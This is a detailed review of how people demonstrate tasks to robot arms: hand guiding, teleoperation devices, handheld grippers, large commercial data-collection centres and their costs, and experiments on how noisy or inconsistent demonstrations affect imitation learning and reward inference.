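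A robot that learns from camera images has another problem, because the person's hands and body are in the picture during teaching but absent later. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the path, reset the scene and had the robot repeat the movement alone. This takes extra time, and it worked badly for pressing a hand-sanitiser pump. They had no force sensor, so the recording contained the position of the robot's hand but not how hard the person had pushed, and the first replay failed. A second replay with a correction succeeded but was jerky. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless counts force as a strength of kinesthetic teaching, because a robot with suitable sensors can record the person's push directly.

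A person who thinks only about the robot's hand may leave the rest of the arm badly placed. A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while the hand stays still, and Vanc and colleagues saw people guide such an arm into positions that suited the immediate movement but not the next one. Two-armed robots are even harder to guide, because a person usually can't move both arms through a continuous movement.

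In an earlier study, *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz compared hand-guiding with teleoperation and reported that teleoperation was uncomfortable. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) cites earlier findings that hand-guided demonstrations contain unnecessary movement and that teleoperated ones are inconsistent.

### Recording only the important poses

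One way to avoid recording every hesitation is to record keyframes. The person moves the arm to a pose, says "Record frame" and goes on to the next, and the robot later joins the poses with a smooth curve. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared this with continuous recording. The 34 participants, all students with no experience of robotics, taught a humanoid robot with seven-joint arms. Some skills had a definite goal, such as stacking a block or closing a box, and others were gestures, such as a salute. The table gives the number of participants at each level of success on the skills with a goal.

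| Way of teaching | Participants | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes that the person could edit | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Editing a slightly faulty example | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Keyframes did worse here partly because people forgot to record the poses needed to move the arm around obstacles. People also skipped practice more often when using keyframes. For gestures, however, two animation experts rated the keyframed versions higher on average, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of three scales. Keyframe demonstrations took 34 seconds on average, and continuous ones took 19. People got the best results by editing a faulty example, but they all did this last, after much more practice.

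Keyframes have a drawback for IRL that the study did not examine. The robot fills in the path and speed between poses, so only the poses are evidence of what the person wants. An algorithm that treats the whole trajectory as a demonstration learns partly from the robot's interpolation.

### No device is best for every task

Vanc and colleagues replayed each of their 168 recordings in the scene where the person had made it, most of them at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

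| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a peg into a bowl | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

Every participant called hand guiding the easiest method, but the joystick succeeded most often on the peg task, which needed little more than a straight reach from above. With only eight participants, the differences in success rate are too small to be strong evidence, but the differences in time are large. On the cable task, even the best method failed in about four out of ten replays, although the scene had not changed since the demonstration.

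Different devices also suit pushing and turning. Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, gave 23 people aged 20 to 65 three minutes to press as many buttons as they could with a six-joint arm, and three minutes to turn knobs. People pressed more buttons with a VR controller but turned more knobs with a 3D mouse. Repeated turns with the VR controller strained the wrist and made people drift off the knob's axis, whereas the mouse needed only a small, steady twist. On the button task, people found the two devices about equally hard to use overall, since the VR controller was more tiring but the mouse was more frustrating.

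Zhou and colleagues added tasks that need a quick movement. On two slow tasks, their 25 participants succeeded about equally often with a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. When they had to flip an object in a pan, 31 per cent of attempts succeeded with VR and none with the SpaceMouse, which turned a sudden flick into steady motion. Demonstrators can't produce a usable recording of such a task with the SpaceMouse, however hard they try. Everyone used VR first, so tiredness may have lowered the SpaceMouse scores, though practice may have raised them.

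Zhou and colleagues conclude that VR gives better demonstrations, but their evidence covers only success, speed and ease, since they did not record the arm's movements or train a robot. *TeleDex* (2026) finds that people collected demonstrations faster with a phone than with a SpaceMouse or keyboard, but speed does not by itself make the demonstrations better.

### Ease and training value can diverge

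Li and colleagues trained robots by imitation learning on three tasks. For each task, one person who had practised equally with every method gave 100 demonstrations by hand guiding, 100 with a VR controller and 100 with a SpaceMouse. Robots trained on hand-guided data succeeded most often at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse on the sanitiser pump because the replayed demonstrations were jerky. The 12 participants in the user study had rated hand guiding as favourably on the pump task as on the others, so their ratings did not reflect the poor quality of the data.

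When asked how they would collect a large dataset, most participants chose teleoperation even though they found hand guiding easier to use, probably because hand guiding takes physical effort and requires replays. Li and colleagues then mixed some hand-guided demonstrations with VR teleoperated ones. Hand-guided data had more consistent actions, and teleoperated data covered a wider range of positions. The best mixtures performed 20 per cent better on average than data from a single method. On the glass task, however, the mixture succeeded 75 per cent of the time and hand guiding alone 70 per cent, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

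Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues compared novices with trained operators in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026). In a simulator, 18 novices and 4 experts used their own hand movements to control a five-fingered robot hand and put a mug in a box. Six of the novices had the same view of the hand as the experts. They succeeded in 53 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent for the experts. Novices also varied more from one successful trial to the next.

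The researchers then trained robots on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, so the novices' failures could not affect the result. Within a limit of 400 steps, a robot trained on the novices' data succeeded about 48 per cent of the time, and one trained on the experts' data 62 per cent. Selecting demonstrations by success is therefore a poor way to ensure quality, because the novices' successful runs were still less useful than the experts'. The comparison used four experts, including the paper's first author.

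The other novices saw the robot hand as a set of dots. One group saw every dot highlighted, and the other saw only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. The second group reported the lowest workload and succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 352 for the first. But when the trained robot received a depth image, the second group's data gave the worst results of the three novice groups, 46 per cent compared with 54 for the first. When the robot received the positions of the dots instead, the second group's data gave slightly better results. Yamaguchi and colleagues favour the explanation that people rely on what they can see, so if the robot cannot see the same thing, behaviour that was consistent for the person looks inconsistent in the data.

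All these robots learned by imitation, so the results apply to reward inference only indirectly. Unsteady movement harms a robot that copies each action, but it may not affect an inferred reward function with a few features if it doesn't change those features. Slow movement could mislead reward inference if speed is a feature. The same eight people took 24 seconds to demonstrate cable wrapping by hand and 65 with a joystick, so an algorithm could infer from the joystick recordings that they wanted the robot to work slowly.

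### Sharing control with the robot

Another approach is to let the robot share the control. Herlant and colleagues programmed the dot on the screen to change modes automatically when this would save the most time. Their 13 participants preferred this to changing modes themselves and thought it was faster, but their times with the two methods did not differ significantly. The researchers had not yet tried it on an arm, which requires a much larger calculation.

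Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, removed the modes. They trained a neural network on earlier demonstrations to compress the motion of a seven-joint arm into two numbers, one for each axis of a joystick. How each axis moves the arm depends on the situation. When the arm holds a cup, for example, one axis might carry the cup level across the table while the other tilts it.

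In the first test, ten people moved a fork above a chosen piece of food and reached the right one in 44 of 50 trials. They were faster than participants in an earlier study who used other kinds of assistance, but the two groups were different people. In a better-controlled second test, eleven people followed a simple apple-pie recipe with both the learned controls and two joysticks that switched between moving and turning the hand. Participants finished faster with the learned controls and found them easier, but did not clearly prefer them, and some said they missed the freedom of the ordinary joysticks.

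Less than seven minutes of hand-guided demonstrations was enough to train the network for the recipe. The controls became erratic in situations those demonstrations didn't cover. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down and could not turn it back. The method also makes the recordings harder to interpret, because they combine what the user wants with how the earlier demonstrators moved. If no earlier demonstrator carried a cup high above the table, the user may be unable to show that they want it carried that way.

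In a more limited form of assistance, an automatic routine performs one stretch of the task. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) inserts such routines into existing simulated demonstrations, at the points where an operator should have started them. With the routines inserted, 165 of 200 demonstrations of one task and 169 of 200 of another still succeeded. The operator has less to do, but the automatic stretch shows only one thing about them, that they would have asked for it.

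### Leader arms and handheld grippers

A leader arm is a second arm, often a smaller copy of the robot's, that the person moves while the robot follows. The person doesn't have to switch modes to move different joints, can feel the joint limits, and keeps their hands out of the robot's view. Pixel's leader arm is 65 per cent of the robot's size, and its motors support its weight and pass on some of the force the robot meets. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) tests the value of touch by comparing a worn device with and without force feedback. On a box-flipping task, people completed 3.3 times as many demonstrations per minute with the feedback, reaching 71 per cent of the rate of people doing the task themselves. Since the device was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that missing touch slows people down, at least when a task depends heavily on force.

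People can also demonstrate a task without the robot arm, using a handheld gripper like the robot's while sensors record its movement. In *ModPack* (2026), a demonstration took 20 seconds with the handheld gripper and 40 seconds when the operator teleoperated the robot. After about an hour of collection with each method, the robot trained on 221 handheld demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, and the one trained on 102 teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 12 of 20. If the two robots were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this result alone is weak evidence of a difference.

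In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), handheld collection was about three times as fast as teleoperation, but robots trained on teleoperated data performed better than those trained only on handheld data. Handheld data is recorded from a different camera position, and a person's arm can make movements that the robot's cannot.

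A few demonstrations on the robot may close most of this gap. *SuperSuit* (2026) compares datasets of 110 demonstrations each. The set recorded without the robot gave much worse results than the teleoperated set, but a mix of 100 demonstrations without the robot and 10 on it came within one success in 20 of the teleoperated set on three tasks. Matching the human's gripper more closely to the robot's also seems to help. Pixel's designers developed the two grippers together, and robots trained on its human demonstrations averaged 82 per cent completion across three tasks. Tao and colleagues slowed these recordings to half speed to let the robot follow them, so they no longer show how fast the person chose to move.

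### Practice and the people in the studies

Practice seems to help, but unevenly. When participants in Vanc and colleagues' study repeated a demonstration, their later attempts were usually more direct and reliable. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, each novice practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times, but a wide gap remained between them and the experts. A better interface can sometimes make up for inexperience. In *SPOT* (2026), three experienced and seven novice operators tested a new way to control a humanoid robot. Novices using it reached a light switch in 12.6 seconds, while the experienced operators took 15.7 seconds with one of the older interfaces.

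None of these studies followed beginners for weeks, so they cannot show how well an ordinary person would eventually learn to control a robot arm. Most participants were young, and many were students. Apart from the three people Herlant and colleagues interviewed, participants in the studies of assistive arms did not need such an arm.

The samples may also leave out the people who find the task hardest. Zhou and colleagues' procedure was to dismiss anyone who could not stack three cubes within three minutes, and Yamaguchi and colleagues withdrew a novice who had not finished practising after 45 minutes. Success rates among the six novices who saw the ordinary robot hand had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so the 20-point advantage of the group that saw the highlighted thumb and index finger could be due to who happened to be in each group.

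Larger samples would give more reliable estimates of how often people fail and which devices help them, but would not show whether participants would want a robot to wrap a cable or pour water the way they did. The experimenters chose the goals and tested only whether participants could reach them.

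## Records of large robot data collections

Volunteers in the user studies practiced with a robot arm for minutes or hours, while the people who record training data for companies and laboratories may operate robots for months. Some of these employers publish the number of robots, people and hours involved. The figures show how much equipment and labor demonstrations require, although most come from the organizations that collected the data, which count in different ways.

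### Early collections

For *RT-1* (2022), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google recorded about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, mostly in mock-ups of office kitchens. That is about 28 per robot per working day. The tasks were short, such as picking up a can or closing a drawer, and the researchers found that a person takes two to four seconds to do one. If the demonstrations were that fast, each robot recorded less than two minutes of movement a day. The robots may have had other work and the fleet may have started small, but recording filled little of their time. A model trained on the data carried out 97 per cent of familiar instructions and 76 per cent of new ones.

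In *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) tried to collect demonstrations in as many places as possible. Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions used 18 identical robots to record 350 hours of successful demonstrations, or 7 hours per person. They took the robots to 564 scenes in 52 buildings. In each new scene they calibrated the cameras and typed in a list of possible tasks, then usually recorded for at most about 20 minutes before moving on. Software picked each task from the list at random so that people would not favour easy tasks and nearby objects.

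Collection is much faster when the robot stays in one place. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) reports that 54 people controlling robots remotely recorded 111 hours of demonstrations in one week, but on only three tasks. The varied demonstrations that suit inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are therefore slower to collect.

### Teleoperation as a job

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of teleoperated demonstrations. It contains 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours and collected on two-armed stations that cost about $8,000 each.

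Private collections are far larger. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which publishes on the website of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports 207,030 collection hours in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). That is 58 times the length of ABC-130K, though some of those hours may have produced no finished recording. AgiBot's site in a Shanghai suburb was running 17 hours a day in May 2025, according to Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025). Operators there steered dozens of humanoid robots through folding T-shirts, making sandwiches and opening doors.

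A centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district covers 10,000 square metres and reproduces 16 working environments at full size, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Every robot there has its own trainer, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. China Daily (2025) projected an output of 5,000 hours a month for a Beijing training ground.

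Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day in San Francisco making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. His employer, Encord, charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026). Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) cites an industry report that put the full cost of an hour of teleoperated data at about $340 in early 2024 and $118 in March 2026. At ABC-130K's average of 38 demonstrations per recorded hour, $118 an hour is about $3 per demonstration and $1,000 is about $26. But *The Data Drought* also suggests a budget of $50,000 to $150,000 for a pilot project with 300 to 1,200 demonstrations, which is about $125 to $167 per demonstration if the larger budget goes with the larger number. If both sets of figures are right, small projects spend most of their money on things other than recording demonstrations.

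### From operator hours to demonstrations

Dozens of state-funded robot training centres have opened across China. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes one in Wuhan with 46 robots and 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts. Its programme manager says it produces about 100 hours of usable data a day. If all 70 trainers work one shift a day, they work 560 hours, or roughly 5.6 for each hour of usable data. If only one trainer per robot works each day, the total is 368 hours, or roughly 3.7 for each usable hour.

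The number of demonstrations in those 100 hours depends on how long each one lasts. The average is 95 seconds in ABC-130K and 17 seconds in DROID.

| | Demonstrations as long as ABC-130K's | Demonstrations as long as DROID's |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per usable hour | 38 | 217 |
| Demonstrations per day | 3,800 | 21,700 |
| Operator time for each, with 70 trainers at work | 8.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
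| Operator time for each, with 46 trainers at work | 5.8 minutes | 1.0 minute |

A demonstration of about a minute and a half therefore takes six to nine minutes of paid time. The extra time presumably goes to resetting objects, faults and breaks as well as failed attempts, so it does not measure how many demonstrations are discarded. The calculation leaves out the employees who label every few seconds of the video. It also rests on one manager's round number. The Economist's *China is spending big on training* reports up to 100 robots at the same centre, so the staffing may have changed too.

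At 100 hours a day, the Wuhan centre could collect as many hours of data as ABC-130K contains in 36 days. The size of a collection therefore depends mainly on funding, at least for tasks that paid operators can repeat in a mock kitchen.

### Practice, fatigue and discarded recordings

The Maniformer team provides some evidence about long practice, which the user studies lack. Six operators who watched the robot on a screen began at about 180 to 400 successful items per hour of effective working time. After five to seven weeks they reached 790 to 1,030. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several at once. The team offers these six as an example, so they may not be typical, and items per hour measures only speed. Still, a gain of two to four and a half times suggests that results from a session of an hour or two greatly underestimate what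 a person can learn to do. It also means that a professional's output is a poor guide to what a robot's owner could manage on the first evening.

The best device depends on how long people have to use it. In the Maniformer team's tests, people worked for about 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before reporting discomfort, but only 19 minutes in a virtual-reality (VR) headset. The VR average excludes the two shortest of nine sessions (3 and 8 minutes) and falls to about 16 minutes if they are included. Zhou and colleagues preferred VR controllers to a SpaceMouse after comparing them on short tasks, but an employer who needs eight hours of work a day has reason to avoid the headset.

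Collectors discard recordings for several reasons, and failure is the easiest to count. DROID's collectors marked about 16,000 attempts as unsuccessful and 76,000 as successful, a failure rate of about 17 per cent. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists the same dataset at about 95,000 trajectories and 500 hours, perhaps because it includes the failures. If so, failed attempts made up a larger share of the recording time than of the number of attempts. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) writes that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data proves useful for training, but he gives no figure.

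A successful recording can also be of little use. Allshire and colleagues found that their general model, trained on many operators' data, could not fold a cardboard box at all. They attributed this partly to operators folding boxes in different ways, and recorded another ten hours under a stricter written procedure. After training on the new recordings, the robot succeeded only 24 per cent of the time.

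Stricter procedures make sense for imitation learning, but they remove the variation between demonstrators that reward inference needs. If one person folds a box slowly to keep the edges sharp and another folds it fast, the difference may reflect what each cares about. Once both follow the same instructions, the recordings reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the procedure.

### Recording people without a robot

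Many companies now collect demonstrations without a robot. They use handheld grippers like those in the user studies, as well as gloves, cameras, and wearable frames that restrict people to robot-like movements. In *DexWild* (2025), ten untrained people recorded 9,290 demonstrations of five tasks with their own hands, while the researchers recorded 1,395 with a robot. The researchers chose how many of each to collect, so the ratio doesn't measure relative speed, but the results do show that people can produce thousands of demonstrations without knowing how to operate a robot.

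Video of ordinary work is cheaper still. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that in May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free in return for footage from cameras under the cleaners' caps. DoorDash pays its couriers to film themselves washing dishes and making beds. According to The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*, a Russian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Scale AI has more than 100,000 hours of such video. One contributor, a medical student in Nigeria, earns $15 an hour. His wage is only part of the cost of an hour of data, but he needs no robot, and no one has to reset a mock kitchen for him.

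The largest published figure is also for recordings of human movement. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person video with continuous head and hand tracking, from an internal collection of a million hours. The Wuhan centre would need 27 years to record a million hours.

Video causes problems later because it doesn't record force or the limits of a particular robot's joints. The Los Angeles Times describes companies moving from head-mounted phones to robot rigs for this reason, while O’Shei regards tracked human movement as the practical way to give robots basic training. Companies can use human video for breadth and a smaller amount of robot data for precision.

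For IRL, recording someone washing dishes at their own sink has one clear advantage over recording a teleoperator, because the person can wash a plate as they like, without a joystick distorting the result. But people who make these recordings to sell may wash differently when nobody is paying them.

### Whose aims the recordings contain

The operators in these collections mostly carry out someone else's wishes. Flores pours coffee because Encord sells recordings of the task. DROID's collectors had more freedom, since they chose the scenes and proposed the tasks, but they labelled each attempt only as a success or a failure. An algorithm could infer from such data what pouring coffee generally involves, but researchers could not check whether it had learned how full Flores likes his own cup, because nobody recorded that preference separately.

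Most of these recordings are used for imitation learning. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-1 to copy the actions in successful demonstrations, and ABC-130K's developers did much the same with newer kinds of network. A network that has to produce motor commands from camera images may need thousands of hours of demonstrations, whereas fitting five or six reward weights may take only a handful. At nine minutes each, ten demonstrations would take an hour and a half, which is not much to ask of a robot's owner. But the owner lacks the operators' weeks of practice, and none of these collections tested whether an untrained person could teach a robot a personal preference.

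Even a skilled operator's reasons can be missing from the recording. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's view and asked operators to pick it up with the robot's nearer hand. Some operators stood in the room and could see the block. A robot trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50 per cent of 30 trials, no better than chance. Others first made the robot lean over and look, and a robot trained on their demonstrations chose correctly every time. Reward inference faces the same difficulty, as in the example of the lorry that no feature recorded.

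### Starting from demonstrations and improving by practice

A robot can also improve by learning from its own attempts, but it usually needs some demonstrations first, because a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed and so never earn a reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail. The robot failed to learn when it was rewarded only for finishing the task. It learned in 50 hours of training with a detailed handwritten reward, but held the hammer awkwardly. Twenty-five human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved its technique.

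The company Physical Intelligence applied this approach to real household and factory tasks in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Its method, RECAP, starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then repeats three steps.

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
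2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. The reward behind this is very simple. Each step costs one point, and a failure costs a large fixed penalty.
3. The robot's model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label on each action. The label is positive if the action worked out sufficiently better than the second network predicted, and an operator's correction always counts as positive. At work, the model receives the positive label as an instruction.

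This practice more than doubled the model's successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on espresso making and folding varied laundry, compared with its performance after training on demonstrations. On the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by half without human corrections. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator standing by to correct mistakes. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

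Amin and colleagues consider human corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but poor for improving details such as speed. Taking over interrupts the robot, and even experts correct it inconsistently. People still have to label the results and put the objects back.

Later systems follow a similar pattern. *RL Token* (2026) starts with π0.6, the model Amin and colleagues built on, and adds a small network that learns from practice and corrections. This made the most delicate part of each task faster and more consistent, though only speed improved on tasks the robot already did well, such as one with an Ethernet cable. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot kept improving on two tasks over several rounds of attempts and corrections, and did better than with demonstrations alone. The operator in *EXPO-FT* (2026) intervened often at first and not at all by the end of training.

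Allshire and colleagues also collected human corrections when their box-folding robot stalled at 24 per cent, because they judged it too expensive to record more full demonstrations for every difficult task. They let the robot work in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours and took over when it struggled. Human control made up about 30 per cent of the data in the first round and 15 per cent in the second. They describe these corrections as crucial to good performance.

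None of this requires an algorithm to infer a reward from demonstrations. In RECAP, engineers wrote the reward formula, and people supplied the rest by judging results. One of Amin and colleagues' tests shows how these judgements can convey a specific preference. They wanted the robot to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, and laid the shirt out so that the robot often got this wrong. They counted only correctly folded shirts as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

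## Training experiments on noisy and inconsistent demonstrations

Allshire and colleagues trained a robot on successful demonstrations of box folding, but it could not fold a box. They blamed this partly on operators who folded boxes in different ways. Other researchers have tested such explanations by keeping the task fixed, varying the demonstrations and counting how often the trained robot succeeds. Nearly all of these experiments use imitation learning.

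### Four kinds of bad data

Researchers use "bad data" to mean at least four things. Some demonstrations fail or are clumsy, as when a person drops a cup or needs three tries to grasp it. Some differ only because nobody repeats a movement exactly, so a person following the same plan reaches a little higher one time than the next. Different people may also choose different strategies that all work. Finally, a recording may include movements the task did not require, because the person paused, took a detour or corrected an overshoot when the camera image lagged or the arm was near its joint limits.

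Small variations between one person's runs are mostly random errors, and they average out. Different strategies don't. Suppose a box 40 cm wide stands in the robot's way. One person steers the robot past it 30 cm to the left of its centre and another 30 cm to the right. If they give equal numbers of demonstrations, a simple network trained to minimise its squared error picks the sideways position a that makes

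½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

as small as possible. The answer is a = 0, which takes the robot into the middle of the box. If 70 per cent of the demonstrations go left, the network aims 12 cm to the left and still hits the box. The average clears the box only when more than five-sixths of the demonstrations go the same way.

Many newer networks produce a range of possible movements instead of one average, so they can represent both routes, but the robot still has to choose one and keep to it.

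### One skilled operator or six mixed ones

Much of the later work reuses demonstrations from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). For several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six people of varying skill recorded 50 each. The table gives success rates for a simple network that receives only the current observation and a network that also retains information from earlier steps.

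| Task | Simple network, one operator | Simple network, six operators | Network with memory, one operator | Network with memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can to a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The six people supplied 50 per cent more demonstrations than the one operator, but the robots trained on them never did better. These networks received the exact positions of objects. When it received camera images instead, the network with memory passed the hammer successfully in 72 per cent of trials after training on the one operator's data and in 42 per cent after training on the group's.

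The single operator was also more skilled than most of the group, so the table doesn't separate the effects of skill and variety. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore divided the six operators into three pairs by skill. On the nut task, the simple network succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the best pair, and 22.0 per cent when trained on 100 from the worst pair, although all the demonstrations had succeeded. Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the best pair's lowered the simple network's success rate from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, but raised the rate for the network with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent.

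Mandlekar and colleagues also tested whether algorithms could use failures. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator put the can in the bin once and threw it outside once. The network with memory, which imitated both kinds of run, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. Algorithms trained with labels showing which runs had earned a reward should have had an advantage, but two well-known ones reached only 44.7 and 6.0 per cent, and the best of the six tested reached 75.3. Amin and colleagues later showed with their RECAP method that robots can learn from labelled failures, though the robot made most of those attempts.

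### What makes demonstrations easy to copy

A robot that copies imperfectly drifts into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, defined the quality of a dataset by how little of this drift it leads to. They proved that, for a task of H steps,

drift ≤ (1/H) × the sum over all steps t of (H − t) × dₜ

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and dₜ measures how much the robot's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the situations the robot reaches at step t. In a task of 100 steps, a difference at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last, because it has longer to lead the robot astray.

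A dataset can therefore be good because the demonstrator acts consistently, which makes dₜ small, or because the data covers the situations the robot will drift into. To compare these two qualities, the researchers replaced the human demonstrator with a program and added two kinds of noise. One disturbed the robot's movement, so the program had to respond to an unexpected position. The other disturbed the program's choice of action. At matching levels, both kinds of noise spread the demonstrations over the same range of situations.

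Disturbing the movement usually helped up to a point, because the recordings then included correct responses to mistakes. Disturbing the choice of action was only moderately worse than disturbing the movement when there were many demonstrations, but much worse when there were few. The nut task was tested with 200 and 50 demonstrations, and steering a point round an obstacle with 1,000 and 10. Random error therefore averages out, but this may take more recordings than a robot's owner would make.

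Consistency is hard to measure in real recordings. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much actions varied in similar situations in Mandlekar and colleagues' demonstrations. On the nut task, the worst pair of operators looked more consistent than the single skilled operator, with an action variance of 0.061 against 0.073. Yet robots trained on the pair's data succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the skilled operator's data succeeded 58 per cent of the time. This is probably because the pair gripped different parts of the nut, which comparing single steps doesn't reveal. The length of the demonstrations was a better guide, at about 350 steps for the worst pair and 150 for the skilled operator.

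### Steering people towards one strategy

In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a robot on one person's demonstrations, then added a few from someone else. In one task, putting a hammer in a drawer, the robot succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time after training on 25 demonstrations. Adding five from another operator raised this to 38.0 per cent, whereas adding five from a different operator lowered it to 4.0 per cent. The latter operator's demonstrations also lowered the success rate of a network with memory, from 43.3 to 8.7 per cent.

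To find the conflicts, the researchers trained five copies of the network. If the copies predicted similar actions in a situation, the researchers treated it as familiar and classed any new action far from the prediction as incompatible. They accepted any action in unfamiliar situations. Removing incompatible actions raised success on the square-nut task from 27.3 to 37.3 per cent for the least compatible operator, but made no difference for the operator who had lowered success on the hammer task to 4.0 per cent.

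Gandhi and colleagues had more success by helping people before and during recording. People first watched five examples of the existing strategy. A light then showed green or red as they demonstrated. If more than 5 per cent of their actions were incompatible, the system rejected the run and showed them its worst moments beside a similar accepted run.

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. After training on 15 demonstrations from one person, who always tilted the pan forward, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Four new people then each gave five unguided demonstrations, in which some of them tilted the pan sideways, and five guided ones. Adding a new person's unguided demonstrations to the original 15 lowered the success rate to 30 per cent on average, while adding the guided ones instead raised it to 85 per cent. Practice may explain some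 of the gain, because everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first. But practice can't explain the result of a simulated task in which the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to guided or unguided recording. In that task, unguided demonstrations lowered the success rate from 13.3 to 9.6 per cent and guided ones raised it to 15.7 per cent.

### Detours and faulty joint readings

Robots can learn unnecessary movements even when every demonstration follows the same strategy. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team trained four robots to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours. The demonstrators' average wrist path was 21.5 cm longer in the worst set than in the cleanest, and the trained robot's was 19.4 cm longer. The robot therefore reproduced about 90 per cent of the added distance, but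 only about 45 per cent of the added jerkiness. The robot trained on the worst set also took 29 per cent longer to finish.

Another of the team's experiments shows that errors can harm training even when they cancel out across a dataset. The team shifted the recorded joint angles by fixed amounts, as a badly calibrated robot would. When the shifts cancelled out, the trained robot succeeded at the precise part of a task in only 20 per cent of 30 trials, compared with 63.3 per cent when trained on correct data. Because the error was constant within each recording, the robot learned several contradictory relations between its joint angles and its movements. But when 25 of the 100 demonstrations were correct and the other 75 had shifts that did not cancel out, it succeeded in 66.7 per cent of trials. A minority of correct recordings was enough to match the success rate from fully correct data,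 at least when the robot could also rely on its cameras.

### How much variety helps

Consistency has become a common recommendation. *Consistency Matters* (Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2024) compared many properties of recorded motion to determine which ones define consistency. *TacMind* (2026), which advises operators collecting touch data, reports that the 2024 study found consistency strongly associated with both task success and performance in new situations. *TacMind* recommends smooth, direct movements with few corrections.

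Demonstrations can also be too uniform, because a robot trained on only one path may be unable to recover when it leaves that path. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured how much variety is useful. Their score combines the number of independent ways in which the shapes of the paths differ with how far the shapes spread. A planning program generated the demonstrations by sending a simulated arm through a point on a circle above its target. The score was 3.67 when the circle was large and the angle of approach could vary freely. When the arm always approached from the same angle, the score fell to 3.00, close to the 2.90 for nearly straight descents, so even paths with long detours can be uniform.

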